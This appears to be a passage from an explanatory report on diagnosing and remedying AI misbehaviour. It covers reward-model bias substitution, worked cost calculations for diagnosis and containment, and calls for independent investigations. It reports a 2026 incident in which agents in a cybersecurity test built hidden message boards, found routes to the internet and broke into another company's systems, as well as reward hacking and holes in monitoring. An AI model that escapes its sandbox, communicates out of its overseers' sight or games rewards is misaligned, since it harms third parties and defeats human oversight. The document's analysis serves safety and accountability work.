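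Reward models are usually tested on a fixed collection of answers, but a trained model soon writes answers unlike those. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed collection can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution, or from an overcorrection that lowers quality without strengthening another bias. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In the example above, even if the reward and the fixed collection were identical, a model that never writes overconfident answers would move to short, careful ones, while a model that sometimes writes them would become overconfident.

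One published correction for length reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a collection of general requests, apparently removing most of the bias. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same request, they found that the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original.

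They propose testing a corrected reward by optimising against it, with either best-of-n sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning. The developer should do this with at least two starting models of different origins, then measure true quality along with length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to certify that a correction had worked. Twelve found higher quality after optimisation but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution.

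Even this test covers only the features the developer measures, and because it compares averages, it can miss changes that leave the average the same. A penalty on the number of files the coding assistant edits might lead it to put sweeping changes into one file. The developer should therefore repeat the whole test of unrequested actions after the repair, including actions the penalty did not target.

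### What a diagnosis is worth

Finding the cause takes time and money, so a developer needs to know whether the answer would change the choice of remedy enough to justify the investigation. In an invented case, the specification is the cause with probability 0.7 and the optimiser with probability 0.3. Reverting the specification costs 1 and retraining the model costs 5. Each remedy works only for its own cause, and an unfixed fault costs 10.

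| Choice | Cost of remedy | Expected cost of an unfixed fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert only | 1 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 4 |
| Retrain only | 5 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 12 |
| Do both | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Do neither | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Choose after learning the cause | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

Without a diagnosis, reverting has the lowest expected loss, at 4. Knowing the cause for certain would reduce the expected loss to 2.2, so a diagnosis is worth at most 1.8. If the retraining experiments needed to find the cause would add a loss of 3, they are not worth running just to choose a remedy.

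An imperfect diagnosis is worth much less. Suppose an investigation identifies the correct cause 80% of the time, whichever cause is responsible. It blames the specification 62% of the time, and that answer is correct in about 90% of those cases, so the developer reverts. When it blames the optimiser, the specification still has a 37% chance of being responsible, and doing both is cheapest. The expected cost is

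0.62 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 + 0.38 × 6 = 3.5,

where 0.06 is the chance that the investigation wrongly blames the specification. This diagnosis saves only 0.5.

Diagnosis is most valuable when the evidence is evenly balanced. If each cause has a probability of 0.5, the best choice without a diagnosis costs 6, and a perfect diagnosis reduces this to 3. A more serious fault makes it more important to act, but raises the value of a diagnosis only up to a limit. If an unfixed fault costs 100 and the probabilities are again 0.7 and 0.3, reverting alone has an expected cost of 31. Applying both remedies still costs 6, so a diagnosis can save no more than 3.8. This may be why OpenAI applied many remedies after the July incident without first isolating each cause, although the calculation assumes that the remedies do not create new faults.

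The developer can also revert the specification first and retrain only if that fails, which would show that the optimiser was responsible. The expected cost is 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5, plus any harm during the trial. If that harm is small, a formal diagnosis beforehand could save only another 0.3. This approach works well for instructions, which a developer can restore in minutes, but badly for rare behaviour, because it might take weeks to learn whether reverting had worked.

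### Containing the behaviour first

The harm that continues during an investigation may outweigh the value of its answer. If the fault in the example causes 0.2 of harm each week and a diagnosis takes ten weeks, the harm reaches 2, which is more than the 1.8 that perfect knowledge could save. If a rollback or restricted use prevents that harm at a loss of 0.05 a week, the loss over ten weeks is only 0.5. Containment should therefore come first when the harm is severe or irreversible, especially if a pause does little harm. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it rolled back GPT-4o before it knew which change had caused the flattery.

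In 2026, OpenAI was slower to contain its agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and found agents using a shared software server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, removed the agents' access, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built another message board out of folder names and found a new route to the internet.

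OpenAI had fixed real security weaknesses, but the agents still had unsolvable tasks, long time limits and the habits they had learned in training. OpenAI says the leaders handling the response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Senator Josh Hawley has called the decision to keep testing reckless, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The danger is more obvious in hindsight, but pausing one internal test would have done little harm compared with an attack on another company.

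OpenAI's staff should now pause an activity if it triggers one of the most severe alerts and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It is also setting thresholds for misbehaviour during training, so that severe cases lead to immediate containment and milder ones lead to changes during the run or before the next one.

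OpenAI also slowed its wider research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and early signs of dangerous cyber capability in Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

These measures limit the damage without removing the disposition that caused it. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Monitoring can also fail. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing.

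Developers should also preserve the evidence when they contain the problem. If a developer deletes the misbehaving model, the logs or the faulty environment, nobody can later test whether a proposed cause was the real one. OpenAI cleared the original message board when it rebuilt the server, but it had kept the old server's storage.

### Independent investigations

The remedy also depends on why a model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action is not enough to establish misalignment, because closer study has usually found benign explanations for worrying behaviour. A model that misunderstood its permissions may need only clearer instructions, while one that deliberately evaded its limits may need retraining and closer monitoring.

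In July 2026, before it examined the Hugging Face incident, METR called for outside researchers to investigate such questions. Its summary of the proposal covers the questions to answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones.

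Those researchers would establish which models and safeguards were involved, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address its causes. METR thinks this would require running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. It also recommends retraining without parts of the data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

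METR (2026) states that its August investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remediation, so METR did not assess whether OpenAI's new graders and environments address the causes of the attack.

One objection to letting developers settle such questions is that they may prefer whichever attribution is cheaper to act on. In the decision example, suppose there is only a 0.3 probability that the specification is the cause, and the developer bears half the cost of an unfixed fault while the public bears the rest. Reverting the specification alone costs the developer 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.5 on average, compared with 6 for applying both remedies. Including the public's losses raises the average cost of reverting alone to 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8, which makes applying both remedies the better choice. The developer therefore has a financial reason to blame the specification even though the optimiser is the more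 likely cause.

This incentive does not prove that any particular developer has misreported a cause. OpenAI attributed the July incident to several expensive problems, including rewards that reinforced cheating, and delayed important training runs in response. But it also decided how far outsiders could check its account. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026). Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside groups such as METR.

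Outside review can also correct honest mistakes. Anthropic ran an automated search of its records for cases in which its models had gained unintended internet access, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission while collecting material to share with METR, found a fourth incident, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A review may also support a developer's conclusions. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of a training error that had let graders read models' written reasoning. That review assessed the evidence OpenAI supplied, whereas the access METR proposes would let outsiders run their own experiments to investigate the cause.
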